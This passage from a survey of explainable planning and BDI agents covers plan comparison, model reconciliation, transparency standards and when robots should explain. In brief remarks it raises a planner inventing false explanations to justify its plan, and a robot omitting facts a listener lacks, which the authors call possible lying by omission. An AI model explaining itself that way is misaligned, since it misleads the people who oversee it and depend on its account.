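4. The user sees both plans side by side, with their differences and costs, and can add another constraint.

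The explainer forces an action into the plan by giving the action a new effect, meaning "this action has been done", and adding that effect to the goal. An ordinary planner can then solve the problem. The nurse scheduler in the previous section uses much the same approach.

In a warehouse example from Krarup and colleagues, the robots Tom and Jerry have to move two pallets. In the original plan, Jerry carries both, and the job takes 20.0 time units. A user may wonder why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since Tom passes that pallet's shelf early on. When the explainer forces Tom to load it, the job takes 23.5 units, so the user learns that Tom could do it but the job would take longer.

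If a colleague asks Jo why he didn't make coffee in the kitchen, the explainer makes the planner include that action, and the resulting plan has a total cost of 14 instead of 12. But if the colleague cares only about effort, the explainer should leave out price and taste. The kitchen is then better, with an effort of 4 compared with 8 for the shop. The explainer can defend Jo's plan only by adding that he also counted taste.

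The method works less well if the colleague asks why Jo didn't go to Ann's office. In the lowest-cost plan that includes going there, Jo walks to the office, turns around and buys his coffee at the shop, for a total cost of 15. The explanation is then that going to the office would cost 3 more, which is true but omits the real reason, that Ann is out. Winikoff's method for explaining choices would have included her absence straight away.

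Fox and colleagues encountered this problem, as did Krarup and colleagues. Fox and colleagues consider a plan for two planetary rovers in which Rover0 takes a rock sample and Rover1 does everything else. If the planner may not use Rover0 for the sample, it gives Rover1 all the work, and the mission takes 63 time units instead of 53. A user might reasonably ask why Rover0 then does nothing. If the planner has to include Rover0 in the plan, it drives the rover to another location and leaves it there.

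In the model, Rover0 can't reach the soil sample, and only Rover1 carries a camera that can take the required picture, so the rock sample is the only task Rover0 can do. Fox and colleagues had to work out this reason themselves, because comparing the plans did not reveal it.

Krarup and colleagues partly address this problem by letting the explainer require a chain of causal links from the forced action to a goal, so that the action has to contribute something. With this requirement, the planner finds no plan in which Jo's walk to Ann's office is useful, but the explainer still has to explain why no such plan exists. In a small user study, participants liked comparing plans, but some also wanted an explanation of the logic behind an action.

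The comparison also depends on the quality of the planner. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 restricted problems, and their planner failed to solve 86 of them within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. Some of those 86 may still have solutions. The delay was otherwise small, with a median of under four extra seconds for each problem they tested.

On harder problems, many of the constraints led to better plans than the original. If a foil is better, the answer to "why not F?" is that the planner hadn't found a plan that good. Krarup and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a user's question can then improve the plan. Since a foil can be better, an explainer also shouldn't present its plan as the best in advance.

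If there is no plan, the explainer has nothing to compare. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) explain such cases through conflicts between goals. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. These two goals form a minimal conflict: the parent can't achieve both but could achieve either one alone. The explainer can name the conflict and propose giving up one of the goals.

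Fouilhé and colleagues' system uses language models to suggest questions, translate the user's own questions and put the computed answers into words, while a conventional program finds the conflicts. In a study with 131 people, users of this version made plans about as good as those of people who chose from fixed questions, averaging 20.8 and 20.5 points out of 27. Users of the language-model version took about 62% of their questions from the suggestions, and the system interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. Fouilhé and colleagues did not check whether its summaries of the answers were correct, so an explanation could be wrong even when the computed answer was right.

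Proving that no plan exists is harder when actions interact with continuous change, such as the motion of a car. No general method can decide every such problem, so a planner's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, therefore adds a separate test of whether the system could reach the goal within set bounds.

### What a BDI agent can explain about its plans

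A BDI agent usually selects a plan that a programmer wrote, so it can explain why it chose the plan much better than it can explain the plan itself. If Jo's library contains the sequence "go to the shop, pay, collect coffee", he can explain that he chose it because he had money and Ann was out. If someone asks why he paid before collecting the coffee, he can only say that the steps come in that order. The simulated platoon likewise couldn't explain why it had to secure the perimeter before its assault.

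Programmers can fill much of this gap by writing down what each action requires and what it changes, and Winikoff's goal-plan trees can store this information. An explainer can then find causal links in a handwritten plan as it would in a computed one.

An explainer for a BDI agent can say "You have to pay before you can collect the coffee", which explains why the plan works without claiming that the agent reasoned this way. "I paid because I worked out that I would need to" would be false, since that reasoning was the programmer's. The interpreter carried out the payment because it was the next step, without inferring that paying would lead to coffee.

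The same applies to the claim that a plan is no worse than the alternatives. An explainer could run a separate planner afterwards and find no better plan than the BDI agent's. This would justify the plan, but it wouldn't faithfully explain the agent's choice unless the agent had made the same comparison. Krarup and colleagues' comparisons have a milder form of this problem, because the planner may not have considered the foil until the user asked about it.

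An agent that plans from first principles, by combining single actions into a new plan, can answer more questions. When Ann is out and Jo has no money on him, the BDI version of Jo can only choose the kitchen. He can truthfully explain that he had no money for the shop, but he can't explain why he didn't withdraw some, because no plan in his library includes that step. The planning version finds the trip to the cash machine, and an explainer can test any foil that its actions allow.

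This ability depends on an accurate model that covers every relevant action. The BDI version needs only plans that work, even if nobody has written down why they work. For an agent with a few fixed routines, adding preconditions and effects to the existing plans is probably enough. Planning from first principles makes more sense if users will often propose alternatives that no programmer thought of.

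Some planners combine the two approaches. *User-Centered Planning* describes plans made of abstract tasks that a planner later breaks down into smaller steps, much as in a goal-plan tree, but these abstract tasks also have preconditions and effects. For example, "buy coffee" could have the precondition of having money and the effect of having coffee. An explainer can then justify the whole task without listing every step, even before the plan is complete. BDI programmers could also give their subgoals preconditions and effects.

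### When events depart from the plan

When something goes wrong and the agent changes its plan, the user may ask why. This is a contrastive question, with the old plan as the foil. To answer it, the explainer needs to know what the old plan relied on.

Fox and colleagues show how an agent can keep track of this, using the example of an underwater vehicle that travels between waypoints to inspect equipment. Once the planner has made a plan, the software collects the facts that the plan's actions require but no action can change, such as which waypoints have a usable route between them. It then checks every new observation against this collection, which is called a filter.

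At time 215 of the mission, the vehicle observes that there is no route between waypoints 32 and 36. The plan includes a move between these waypoints at time 401, so the observation violates the filter and the vehicle replans. The explanation includes the assumption that proved false and the later step that depended on it. The vehicle also detects the problem long before the planned move.

If Ann is in when Jo sets off for her office, his filter would include her being there. If someone tells him on the way that she has left, he can change his plan at once and explain why. The BDI version of Jo finds out only when he tries to get a pod and fails. The explainer by Winikoff and colleagues then leaves out the condition that Ann is in her office, which the filter would have stored.

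The filter leaves out facts that the agent's own actions can change, so it wouldn't detect that Jo had lost the money he had just withdrawn.

It can also help explain why an agent did not replan. If the kitchen closes while Jo is on his way to the shop, he can answer that nothing in his plan depends on the kitchen. If the kitchen instead gets a better coffee machine, his plan still works but may no longer be the best one, so explaining why he kept walking would require a new comparison of costs. If the agent is delayed, as when a current slows the underwater vehicle, the explainer has to show that the schedule has enough slack.

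Agents can also record why they replanned. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) describes a system for robots that move objects, in which every call to the planner comes with a reason. The robot may be making its first plan, correcting it after a discovery, responding to a check of the plan, or recovering from a failed action. It also records where and when it last saw each object now out of view. With these records, a robot could explain that it went to the wrong shelf because it had last seen the cup there, and that it changed its plan when it found the cup elsewhere. The category of reason alone would not be enough, since "a failed action" doesn't identify which action failed or why.

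*Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (Bercher, Biundo and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that combines plan repair and explanation to help people set up a home theatre. In the evaluation, it was most useful to people who knew little about the subject.

*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) still listed changes of plan among the open questions, along with how an agent should explain events that its model doesn't cover. Suppose Jo arrives to find the shop closed for a staff party, and his model contains nothing about opening hours. No fact in his filter has changed, and every recorded precondition for paying still holds. He can report that he tried to pay and failed, but he can't give the reason because his model has no term for it.

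## Modelling what the listener believes

The household robot that drove to the dishwasher before collecting any cups could explain that the door was closed. That would satisfy a user who thought the door was open, but not one who could see it was closed and expected the robot to open it with a cup in its gripper. The second user needs to know that the robot can't open the door while holding something. Both users judge the detour by what they think the robot knows and can do.

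Most of the explainers in the previous sections use only the agent's own program or model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call such an explanation a soliloquy. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) warns that a listener whose beliefs differ from the agent's will misunderstand it. Chakraborti and colleagues propose model reconciliation, in which the agent corrects the listener's model until the plan makes sense in it.

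### Two models of one robot

A planning model M contains the initial situation, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. Model reconciliation uses two such models: Mᴿ, which the robot plans with, and Mᴴ, the human's model of the robot. Mᴴ differs from the human's model of her own abilities, since she may be able to open a dishwasher while holding a cup and know that the robot can't. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, point out that a robot therefore can't generally learn Mᴴ by watching how people do the task.

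Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and let C\*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot has to explain a plan π\* when

C(π\*, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ), but C(π\*, Mᴴ) > C\*(Mᴴ).

The plan is optimal in the robot's model, but in the human's model it either costs more than another plan or doesn't work at all. An explanation E is a set of changes to Mᴴ, each of which brings it closer to Mᴿ. If M̂ is the human's model after these changes, the explanation is complete when

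C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂).

The listener then can't find a better plan than π\* in her updated model. If she names a specific alternative, or foil, π′, the explainer only has to show that C(π\*, M̂) ≤ C(π′, M̂), which may take fewer changes to her model.

### The robot that has to tuck its arm

The standard example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, because otherwise it may topple over. Its task is to take a block to another location, and its plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. The human supervising it doesn't know three facts:

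- **a:** Moving requires a tucked arm.
- **b:** Moving requires a lowered torso.
- **c:** Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

She therefore sees no reason for the robot to tuck its arm. If every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 in her model, and the same plan without tucking costs 3. The following table shows how each possible explanation would change this:

| Facts the robot gives her | Cost of its plan in her updated model | Lowest cost in that model | Complete? |
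|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3 | no |
| a | 4 | 4 | yes |
| b | the plan fails | 4 | no |
| c | 4 | 3 | no |
| a and b | the plan fails | 5 | no |
| a and c | 4 | 4 | yes |
| b and c | 4 | 4 | yes |
| a, b and c | 4 | 4 | yes |

Fact a alone is enough for the listener to accept the plan. But if she later reads in the manual that the torso has to be low (fact b), the plan stops making sense to her. She doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so she thinks the robot forgot a step.

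An explanation can fully justify a plan and still leave the listener unprepared to operate the robot. After hearing only fact a, she has no reason to think that the torso's height matters, so she may drive the robot with its torso raised if she takes over the controls.

### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues compare four kinds of explanation, which differ in how many of the differences between the models they include:

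| Kind | What it includes | For Fetch | Complete? | Could further facts about the robot overturn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | every difference between the two models | a, b and c | yes | no, because no differences remain |
| Plan patch | every difference that concerns an action in the plan | a, b and c | not always | yes |
| Minimally complete | the fewest changes that make the plan optimal | a | yes | yes |
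| Minimally monotonic | the fewest changes that make the plan optimal and keep it optimal whatever else she learns about the robot's model | b and c, or a and c | yes | no |

The plan patch works for Fetch only because all three facts concern tucking and moving, which are both in the plan. Suppose the listener wrongly believes a short corridor is open, and the robot takes a longer route. A plan patch would show her that the longer route is passable, but not that the short corridor is blocked, which is what she needs to know. It may also include details she doesn't need.

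Chakraborti and colleagues give b and c as the monotonic explanation for Fetch. By their definition, a and c would do equally well, and they acknowledge that there can be several such explanations. A listener might prefer a and c, because if she knows only b and c, she could still ask why the robot didn't lower its torso and leave its arm out, which would also cost 4 in her model. Both explanations satisfy the completeness condition, which requires only that no other plan is better than the robot's.

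To find a minimally complete explanation, the explainer starts from the human's model and tries changes until the robot's plan is optimal in it. To find a monotonic explanation, it starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts that it can safely leave out. With n differences between the models, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and testing each one means solving a planning problem.

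Chakraborti and colleagues removed ten facts from the human's model in a standard block-stacking exercise. The minimally complete explanations contained two or three facts and took between 12 seconds and about two minutes to find. The monotonic ones contained three to five and took between five and 18 minutes. On one problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences between the models but almost two hours with ten. In a logistics exercise with five differences, the explanations needed four or five of the facts, so little could be left out.

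### How people gave and used these explanations

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a simulated search and rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while its commander outside has one from before the disaster.

In the first experiment, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on a teammate's map. The researchers analysed answers from 22 people. The 12 who were asked to show that each plan was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference between the maps. The ten who were asked to do so with as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can evidently produce such explanations, but they didn't prefer them unless asked to be brief.

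Participants were more confident that map changes were necessary for an explanation than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the cost of the route with that of alternatives. Some left out facts the commander could infer from watching the robot. For example, if it has just driven through a corridor she thought was blocked, she can work out the corridor is open. The 2017 method doesn't leave out such facts, which can be done only after the robot has acted.

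In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one, and asking for an explanation reduced their score by five. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

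This result is weaker than it sounds because the correct answer was "optimal" whenever the robot gave a model patch or a minimally complete explanation, so people who simply believed the robot would also have scored well. The plan patches provide better evidence. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), a plan patch could prove only that the plan worked, and participants still tended to judge correctly. But no comparison group judged the plans without explanations. None of the plans would have failed, either, so the study can't show whether the increased trust was warranted.

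A robot can also avoid explaining itself by doing what the human expects, even if that plan is less efficient. In the same study, the robot's optimal plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed explanations of 2.5 map changes on average. The plans that people expected needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one change. On these maps, a short explanation let the robot follow a much more efficient plan.

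### When the robot doesn't know the listener's model

The researchers had supplied the commanders' maps and so knew exactly what was on them, but in practice a robot seldom knows what its listener believes.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe a method for a robot that can identify which facts its listener may or may not know. In their example, a commander may or may not know about two paths, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether it needs them to clear rubble. These four uncertain facts give 2⁴ = 16 possible models of what the commander believes. A conformant explanation is a single set of changes that makes the robot's plan optimal in all of them.

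Instead of testing all 16 models, the explainer constructs the most permissive one, in which plans succeed most easily, and the most restrictive one. If the robot's plan is optimal in the permissive model and works in the restrictive one, it is optimal in every model in between. It works in each of them, and any better plan that worked in one of them would also work in the permissive model, where the robot's plan is already optimal.

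A conformant explanation often includes things the listener already knows. The robot can avoid this by first asking her, for example, whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she does, its plan may already make sense to her. Sreedharan and colleagues note an ethical problem: the robot uses such questions to find out which facts it can leave out, including facts the listener doesn't know, and this could count as lying by omission.

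If the robot has no candidate models, it can assume that the listener knows a simplified version of its own model. When the listener proposes an alternative, the robot adds only the facts that rule it out. A designer could also collect data on which statements make a plan's steps acceptable to people, but this works only if later listeners resemble the people who provided the data. Other methods, such as those in *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) and *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), use a dialogue with the listener.

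A system can't always ask its listener what they believe. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) deals with reports for the next worker on a task, who may not have been chosen when the system writes them. The system therefore estimates the state of the task as well as it can, without modelling the reader.

### When the listener can't find the best plan

The completeness condition also assumes that a listener with the right facts can work out that no better plan exists, but people don't plan that well. In the 2018 study, participants asked for an explanation in about a third of the cases where the plan was already optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the difficulty of checking the plans. Listeners who struggle to check a plan need help with the reasoning, such as the side-by-side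 comparison of plans by Krarup and colleagues.

The explainer can also spread the facts out. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, had people supervise a simulated Mars rover and mark each of its actions as questionable or not. Two of the 30 actions were random ones that the researchers had inserted. The introduction left out some facts about the rover, such as that it had limited storage and had to calibrate its camera. Participants also had to solve puzzles on the side. The analysis covered 94 people in five groups:

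| How the rover gave the facts | Accuracy | Actions marked as questionable |
|---|---|---|
| all at the start (minimally complete) | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| one at a time, at arbitrary moments | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| when an action would otherwise surprise the listener (three versions) | 85.2–87.2% | 4.9–5.3 |

Splitting up the explanation didn't help unless the facts came when people needed them. Well-timed facts reduced false alarms, but the study can't show whether these facts also made people more likely to miss real errors, because Zakershahrak and colleagues excluded everyone who had failed to notice the two random actions.

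The order of the facts may matter too. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) suggest that people revise the plan they expect after each new fact in an explanation. The researchers therefore learned an order from people's own explanations, and this order changed the expected plan more smoothly. In a test about escaping from a damaged nuclear plant, 26 of 27 people found the correct route with the learned order, compared with 41 of 48 with a random order. The difference could easily be due to chance, although participants also reported a lower workload with the learned order.

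### When the robot is wrong

Model reconciliation, as Chakraborti and colleagues define it, only moves the human's model towards the robot's, so the robot cannot invent facts to make its plan look good. They point out that a planner without this restriction could search for false explanations in the same way. A robot that keeps to the restriction can still be mistaken. If its camera wrongly detects a blocked corridor, the robot will give the commander a complete explanation of its detour and persuade her that the corridor is blocked.

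Zakershahrak and colleagues note that an explanation may expose such an error, since the human may recognise that the robot's model is incorrect. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, assume that neither side starts with a complete model. The human can interrupt when the robot does something odd, and the robot can ask when the human does something unexpected. A language model handles the conversation, and either side's model can change as a result.

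### Working out the mismatch from a question

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system that addresses two of these problems, not knowing what the listener believes and the robot itself being mistaken. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. It has no model of the user, so it uses her question to infer what she must believe.

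If she asks, "Why can you not grasp the greenish cup?", she presumably thinks that the robot knows about such cups, sees this one and could grasp it. A language model extracts the action and the object from the question, and the system compares them with the robot's data in this order:

1. **Known objects.** If the robot has no entry for this kind of object, it explains that it doesn't know the object.
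2. **Available actions.** If the robot could do the action right now, it answers that it can, and there is no mismatch to explain.
3. **Objects in view.** If the robot knows the object but hasn't located one, it explains that it doesn't see it.
4. **Blocked actions.** If a precondition is missing, the robot names it. If the action isn't on the list of blocked actions either, it explains that it has no training for it.

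The language model is needed because the user and the robot use different names for the same object. The user's "greenish cup" may be *green_mug* in the robot's database.

The user can also contradict the answer. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that it is closed, and the robot corrects its belief. If she says the robot has missed an object, it first checks its camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If it still can't see the object, it accepts her word and adds it. It also accepts her word about a precondition, such as a door being open, so a mistaken user could give it a false belief. She can't teach it new kinds of objects or actions this way, because that often takes an expert.

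Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every case in which the robot hadn't located an object. It was 79% accurate on missing preconditions, and many of the errors came from names like *ikea_bagganas*, the robot's term for a kitchen cabinet. A short dictionary of such names raised accuracy to 92%. Its suggestions for finding an object were correct 78% of the time. A vision-language model that saw the same images but had no access to the robot's data did considerably worse, so the explanations depended on what the robot had stored.

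One of the researchers and the language model that generated the answers both graded them. Their grades agreed closely, but neither grader was independent, and no users have judged the system yet. The system also handles only questions about single actions. It avoids the problem of the unknown listener by asking what she got wrong about one action, whereas the original method is meant to show her that a whole plan is the best one.

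### What a BDI agent would have to reconcile

A BDI agent usually doesn't look for the cheapest plan, so the completeness condition has to change. A natural substitute is to ask which plan the interpreter would have selected if the listener's picture of the agent were correct. Let B be the agent's beliefs, L its plan library and V its preferences, and let sel(B, L, V, e) be the plan it selects for an event e. The explainer then looks for the smallest set of corrections to the listener's versions Bᴴ, Lᴴ and Vᴴ that gives

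sel(B̂ᴴ, L̂ᴴ, V̂ᴴ, e) = sel(Bᴿ, Lᴿ, Vᴿ, e).

Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, assume two parties who may have different views of an agent's beliefs, plans and external events, and represent each view as a trace. The parties gradually reveal their traces until they find where the traces differ. A person has no written trace to compare, so the explainer would first have to learn from her questions what she thinks happened.

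The household robot shows why it matters where the mismatch lies. Suppose its library also contains a plan for setting a cup down on the worktop while it opens the dishwasher. Three users could ask why it drove to the dishwasher first, and each would need a different answer:

| Where the mismatch lies | What the user thinks | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The dishwasher is open. | "The door is closed." |
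| Plan library | The robot can open the door with a cup in its gripper. | "I can only open the door with an empty gripper." |
| Preferences | The robot will bring a cup and set it down to open the door. | "I prefer not to set cups down on the way, because they might break." |

If the mismatch is in the beliefs, either side may be wrong. The user may have just opened the dishwasher herself, so the robot should check the door before correcting her. The correction can also be useful beyond the one action. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), trainees who see what a simulated agent actually believed may notice their own false assumptions about the agent.

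If the mismatch is in the plan library, the robot's account of its own program is correct, and the user has to change her expectations. She may still be right that a better robot could open the door with a cup in its gripper, but a programmer would have to write that plan.

The question alone often doesn't show which of the two mismatches prompted it. Davies and Esfandiari trace a foil to the triggers and context conditions in the program, which can show that the plan the user expected was unavailable. But she may have been wrong about whether the plan's context condition held, or she may not have known that the plan had one. The robot can cover both cases by answering that the door was closed and that it needs an empty gripper to open it. This is a small conformant explanation, and it adds only a few words.

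If the mismatch is in the preferences, telling the user what the robot prefers may not satisfy her. She may think her cups are sturdy and the robot should skip the detour. Under both the original completeness condition and its BDI version, the detour counts as explained once she knows the robot's priorities, even if she thinks they are foolish and wants them changed.

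## Fitting the explanation to the listener's role and the moment

A robot's owner and the programmer who maintains it may need different explanations of the same decision, even if they agree on everything the robot believed. If the robot refuses to bring a beer, the owner wants to know which rule stopped it, and the programmer may want to know which plan the interpreter selected. Neither wants an explanation every time the robot does something ordinary.

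### One log, three levels

Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, produce explanations for three roles from the same log. Developers get an implementation level, which includes the details of the programming language. Software designers get a design level, which describes the agent in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. End users get a domain level, which covers only the service the system provides. The process has three steps:

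1. The interpreter logs events while the agent runs, so the programmer doesn't have to add anything to the agent's code.
2. The software turns the log into a narrative, a sequence of sentences about the events that matter at the chosen level.
3. The reader picks an event from the narrative and asks why it happened. The explanation consists of the earlier events that caused it.

Their example is a textbook robot that fetches beer for its owner, subject to a daily limit from the Department of Health. When the owner has had too many, the robot sends an apology instead. The same refusal looks like this at the three levels:

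| Level | The event in the narrative | The answer to "why?" |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The robot refused to deliver the beer. | The request was over the daily limit. |
| Design | The robot told the owner *too_much(beer)*. | It had an intention to handle the failure of the goal *has(owner, beer)*, using the plan *too_much_beer*. |
| Implementation | The internal action *.send* finished. | The agent had created the goal *has(owner, beer)*. |

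Only the first answer would help the owner. The design-level answer doesn't mention the limit except through the plan's name, which is *p__3* in the working prototype. The implementation-level answer contains even less, but the narrative around it lists the plans the agent considered and their conditions.

That narrative can help a programmer find a mistake. In one test, Yan and colleagues removed the line that records that there is beer in the fridge after a delivery. The robot then ordered more beer, and the ordinary console output showed a second delivery without any reason for it. The narrative showed that the robot had selected the plan for when no beer is available, which points to the missing line. In another test, they removed the step that opens the fridge. The narrative then showed only that getting the beer had failed, because the agent had no information about why its action didn't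 work.

### How the levels fit together

Yan and colleagues define a level as Lᵢ = ⟨Eᵢ, bᵢ, ρᵢ⟩, where i is 0 for implementation, 1 for design and 2 for domain. Eᵢ is the set of events at that level. The function bᵢ links each event to the events one level down that it came from, and ρᵢ gives the events at the same level that explain it. For example, the software adds "new intention" to the design narrative when the log contains both "plan selected" and "intention created". Every event above the lowest level must come from at least one event one level down, so the software can't add an event that has no basis in the log.

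Explanations at different levels also have to agree. If event e′ explains event e at one level, the lower-level events beneath e′ must help explain those beneath e. Yan and colleagues' example functions don't meet this condition. At the design level, an intention explains an action, and the intention comes partly from the log entry for selecting a plan. At the implementation level, only the goal explains the same action, not the selection of the plan. Both explanations are true, but they give a designer and a developer different reasons for the action. Yan and colleagues describe the implementation-level function as quite simple and expect to improve it.

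The rules can also produce a false statement. After the robot apologises, the log marks the goal of the owner having a beer as achieved, because the plan for handling the failure finished. The rule for achieved goals would include this in the design narrative, although the owner has no beer.

### Why the prototype has no answer for the owner

The prototype covers the implementation and design levels but not the domain level. One set of implementation events works for every program in Jason, and the design events should suit BDI agents in general. Someone who knows what the system is for has to write the domain level separately for each application.

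For the beer robot, that person would have to list events such as "beer request refused due to daily limits", decide which events explain which others, and specify how to recognise each one in the design narrative. For instance, the robot has refused a request if it drops the goal of bringing a beer and selects the plan *too_much_beer*. Documents that describe step by step what the system should do contain much of this information, but not the links to the agent's plans, which two experts could reasonably choose differently.

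A domain-level answer can also hide a mismatch with the code. In its apology, the robot says the limit is ten beers a day, but the printed program refuses only if the owner has already had more than ten, so it would serve an eleventh. An owner who counted would have good reason to doubt the explanation, and a programmer would have to read the rule to find the error.

The prototype reads saved logs after a run ends and can't answer "why not" questions. Yan and colleagues haven't yet tested it with users, so it isn't known whether people benefit from having several levels.

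### What IEEE 7001 requires

In 2021, the engineering organisation IEEE published IEEE 7001-2021, a standard that sets testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the five groups the standard is meant to serve: users, certifiers, investigators, expert advisers in legal cases, and the wider public.

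Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of the standard, which rates a system from 0 to 5 separately for each group. In shortened form, the draft requires the following of robots:

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | a recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
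| 2 | an interactive version of the manual | a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | a function that answers "why did you just do that?" | the same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | a function that answers "what would you do if …?" | the reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | not defined | tools for visualising the log |

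Certifiers need evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system, and at higher levels they may need the source code. Lawyers and expert witnesses use what the other groups receive, along with company records such as an ethical risk assessment. For the public, a robot should first identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add information about the data it collects.

Koeman and colleagues' button is an example of the level 3 function for users, and the dry run proposed for the rover in the waste store could provide the level 4 function. A BDI agent is also well suited to level 4 for investigators, because its trace can include the beliefs and goals behind a decision. Yan and colleagues' domain level would suit users, while an investigator would probably want all three of their levels.

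The draft sets a low minimum, since a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A robot with a good manual and no log would comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to publish the level for every group and to choose the levels according to the risks. In one of their examples, a fictional company designs a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company decides against a "why" function because lights and sounds can indicate the robot's few behaviours, but it includes a log of high-level decisions for investigators.

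The draft defines transparency as honest information in a form meaningful to the person who receives it. But the test for each level is whether the required feature is present. A robot that explained its refusal by naming plan *p__3* would have a "why" function, but few owners would find the answer meaningful.

The working group also discussed whether a log is enough or people need an explanation of it. An explanation is easier to use, but it is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors. This is a good reason to give investigators the log even when the robot can explain itself.

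### Surprise and the wish for an explanation

A robot that explained every step would soon annoy the people around it. Wang and colleagues surveyed 33 students and academics about a kitchen robot to find out when people want an explanation. Participants saw a picture of the kitchen and read at least three of six scenarios, each with an action likely to be unexpected, such as the trip to the closed dishwasher. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

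Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 5.62. The fitted model is

odds = 0.22 × 3.30ˢ, where s is the surprise rating.

If s, the surprise rating, runs from 1 to 5 as in the questionnaire, the model gives a 42% chance that someone who isn't surprised at all wants an explanation. The chance rises to 71% at a rating of 2 and 99% at a rating of 5. A robot that explained only very surprising actions would therefore leave many people without an explanation they wanted.

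The interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 responses came from only 33 people and the reported model doesn't account for that. Every scenario also contained an action meant to surprise, so the survey can't show how often people want explanations of routine actions. Saying yes to an explanation in a questionnaire also takes less effort than listening to one while cooking.

Participants also rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation. The examples here are illustrations for the dishwasher case:

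| Content | Mean rating out of 5 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Key context | 4.38 | "I'm going to open the dishwasher, because it is closed and I can't open it while holding cups." |
| Key context and a redundant action | 4.06 | the same, plus "Then I'll drive to the table." |
| Many current beliefs | 3.88 | the same facts among others, such as where the cups are |
| Many current intentions | 3.34 | a list of the steps the robot intends to take |
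| High-level goal | 1.59 | "I'm putting away the cups." |
| The action alone | 1.53 | "I'm driving to the dishwasher." |

The low rating for the high-level goal doesn't contradict Broekens and colleagues, who suggested the parent goal as the best default. They meant the nearest goal above an action, which here would be opening the dishwasher. The high-level goal is the user's own order, so she learns nothing from hearing it again. The survey didn't test the nearest goal by itself.

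The large gap between the top and bottom of the table is convincing, but the smaller gap between the first two rows is less so because Wang and colleagues report no statistical test of it.

### Deciding when to speak

Wang and colleagues turned these results into two algorithms. The first decides whether an action needs an explanation. For each action a, the robot stores a set N(a) of the actions the user expects to follow it. If the next action b is not in N(a), the robot explains b and adds b to N(a).

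Suppose the robot has just confirmed the order to load the cups, and the only action in N(*confirmOrder*) is driving to the table. The robot's next action, driving to the dishwasher, isn't in the set, so the robot explains it. It won't explain that action again when it follows confirming an order.

The robot has to make this comparison across plans. The published pseudocode compares only neighbouring steps within one plan, so it would never check a plan's first step. Driving to the dishwasher is the first step of the plan for opening it, so the pseudocode would miss the case that motivates the method. Wang and colleagues' overview avoids the problem by comparing each action with the last one the robot performed.

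The sets can start out empty, in which case the robot explains every action the first time it follows another. A programmer can also fill them with pairs that people expect, such as opening a door and then going through it. This is a very simple model of the user, and it misses several situations in which she would probably want an explanation:

| Situation | What the robot does | Why the user may want an explanation |
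|---|---|---|
| The camera wrongly reports a closed door, and the robot drives to an open dishwasher. | It stays silent, because it has explained this pair of actions before. | She can see that the door is open. |
| The user was out of the room when the robot gave its first explanation. | It stays silent. | She has never heard the reason. |
| The robot opens and closes the door over and over. | It stays silent after the first round. | Each action is normal, but the repetition isn't. |
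| The robot receives the order and doesn't move. | It has no next action to check. | She expected it to start. |

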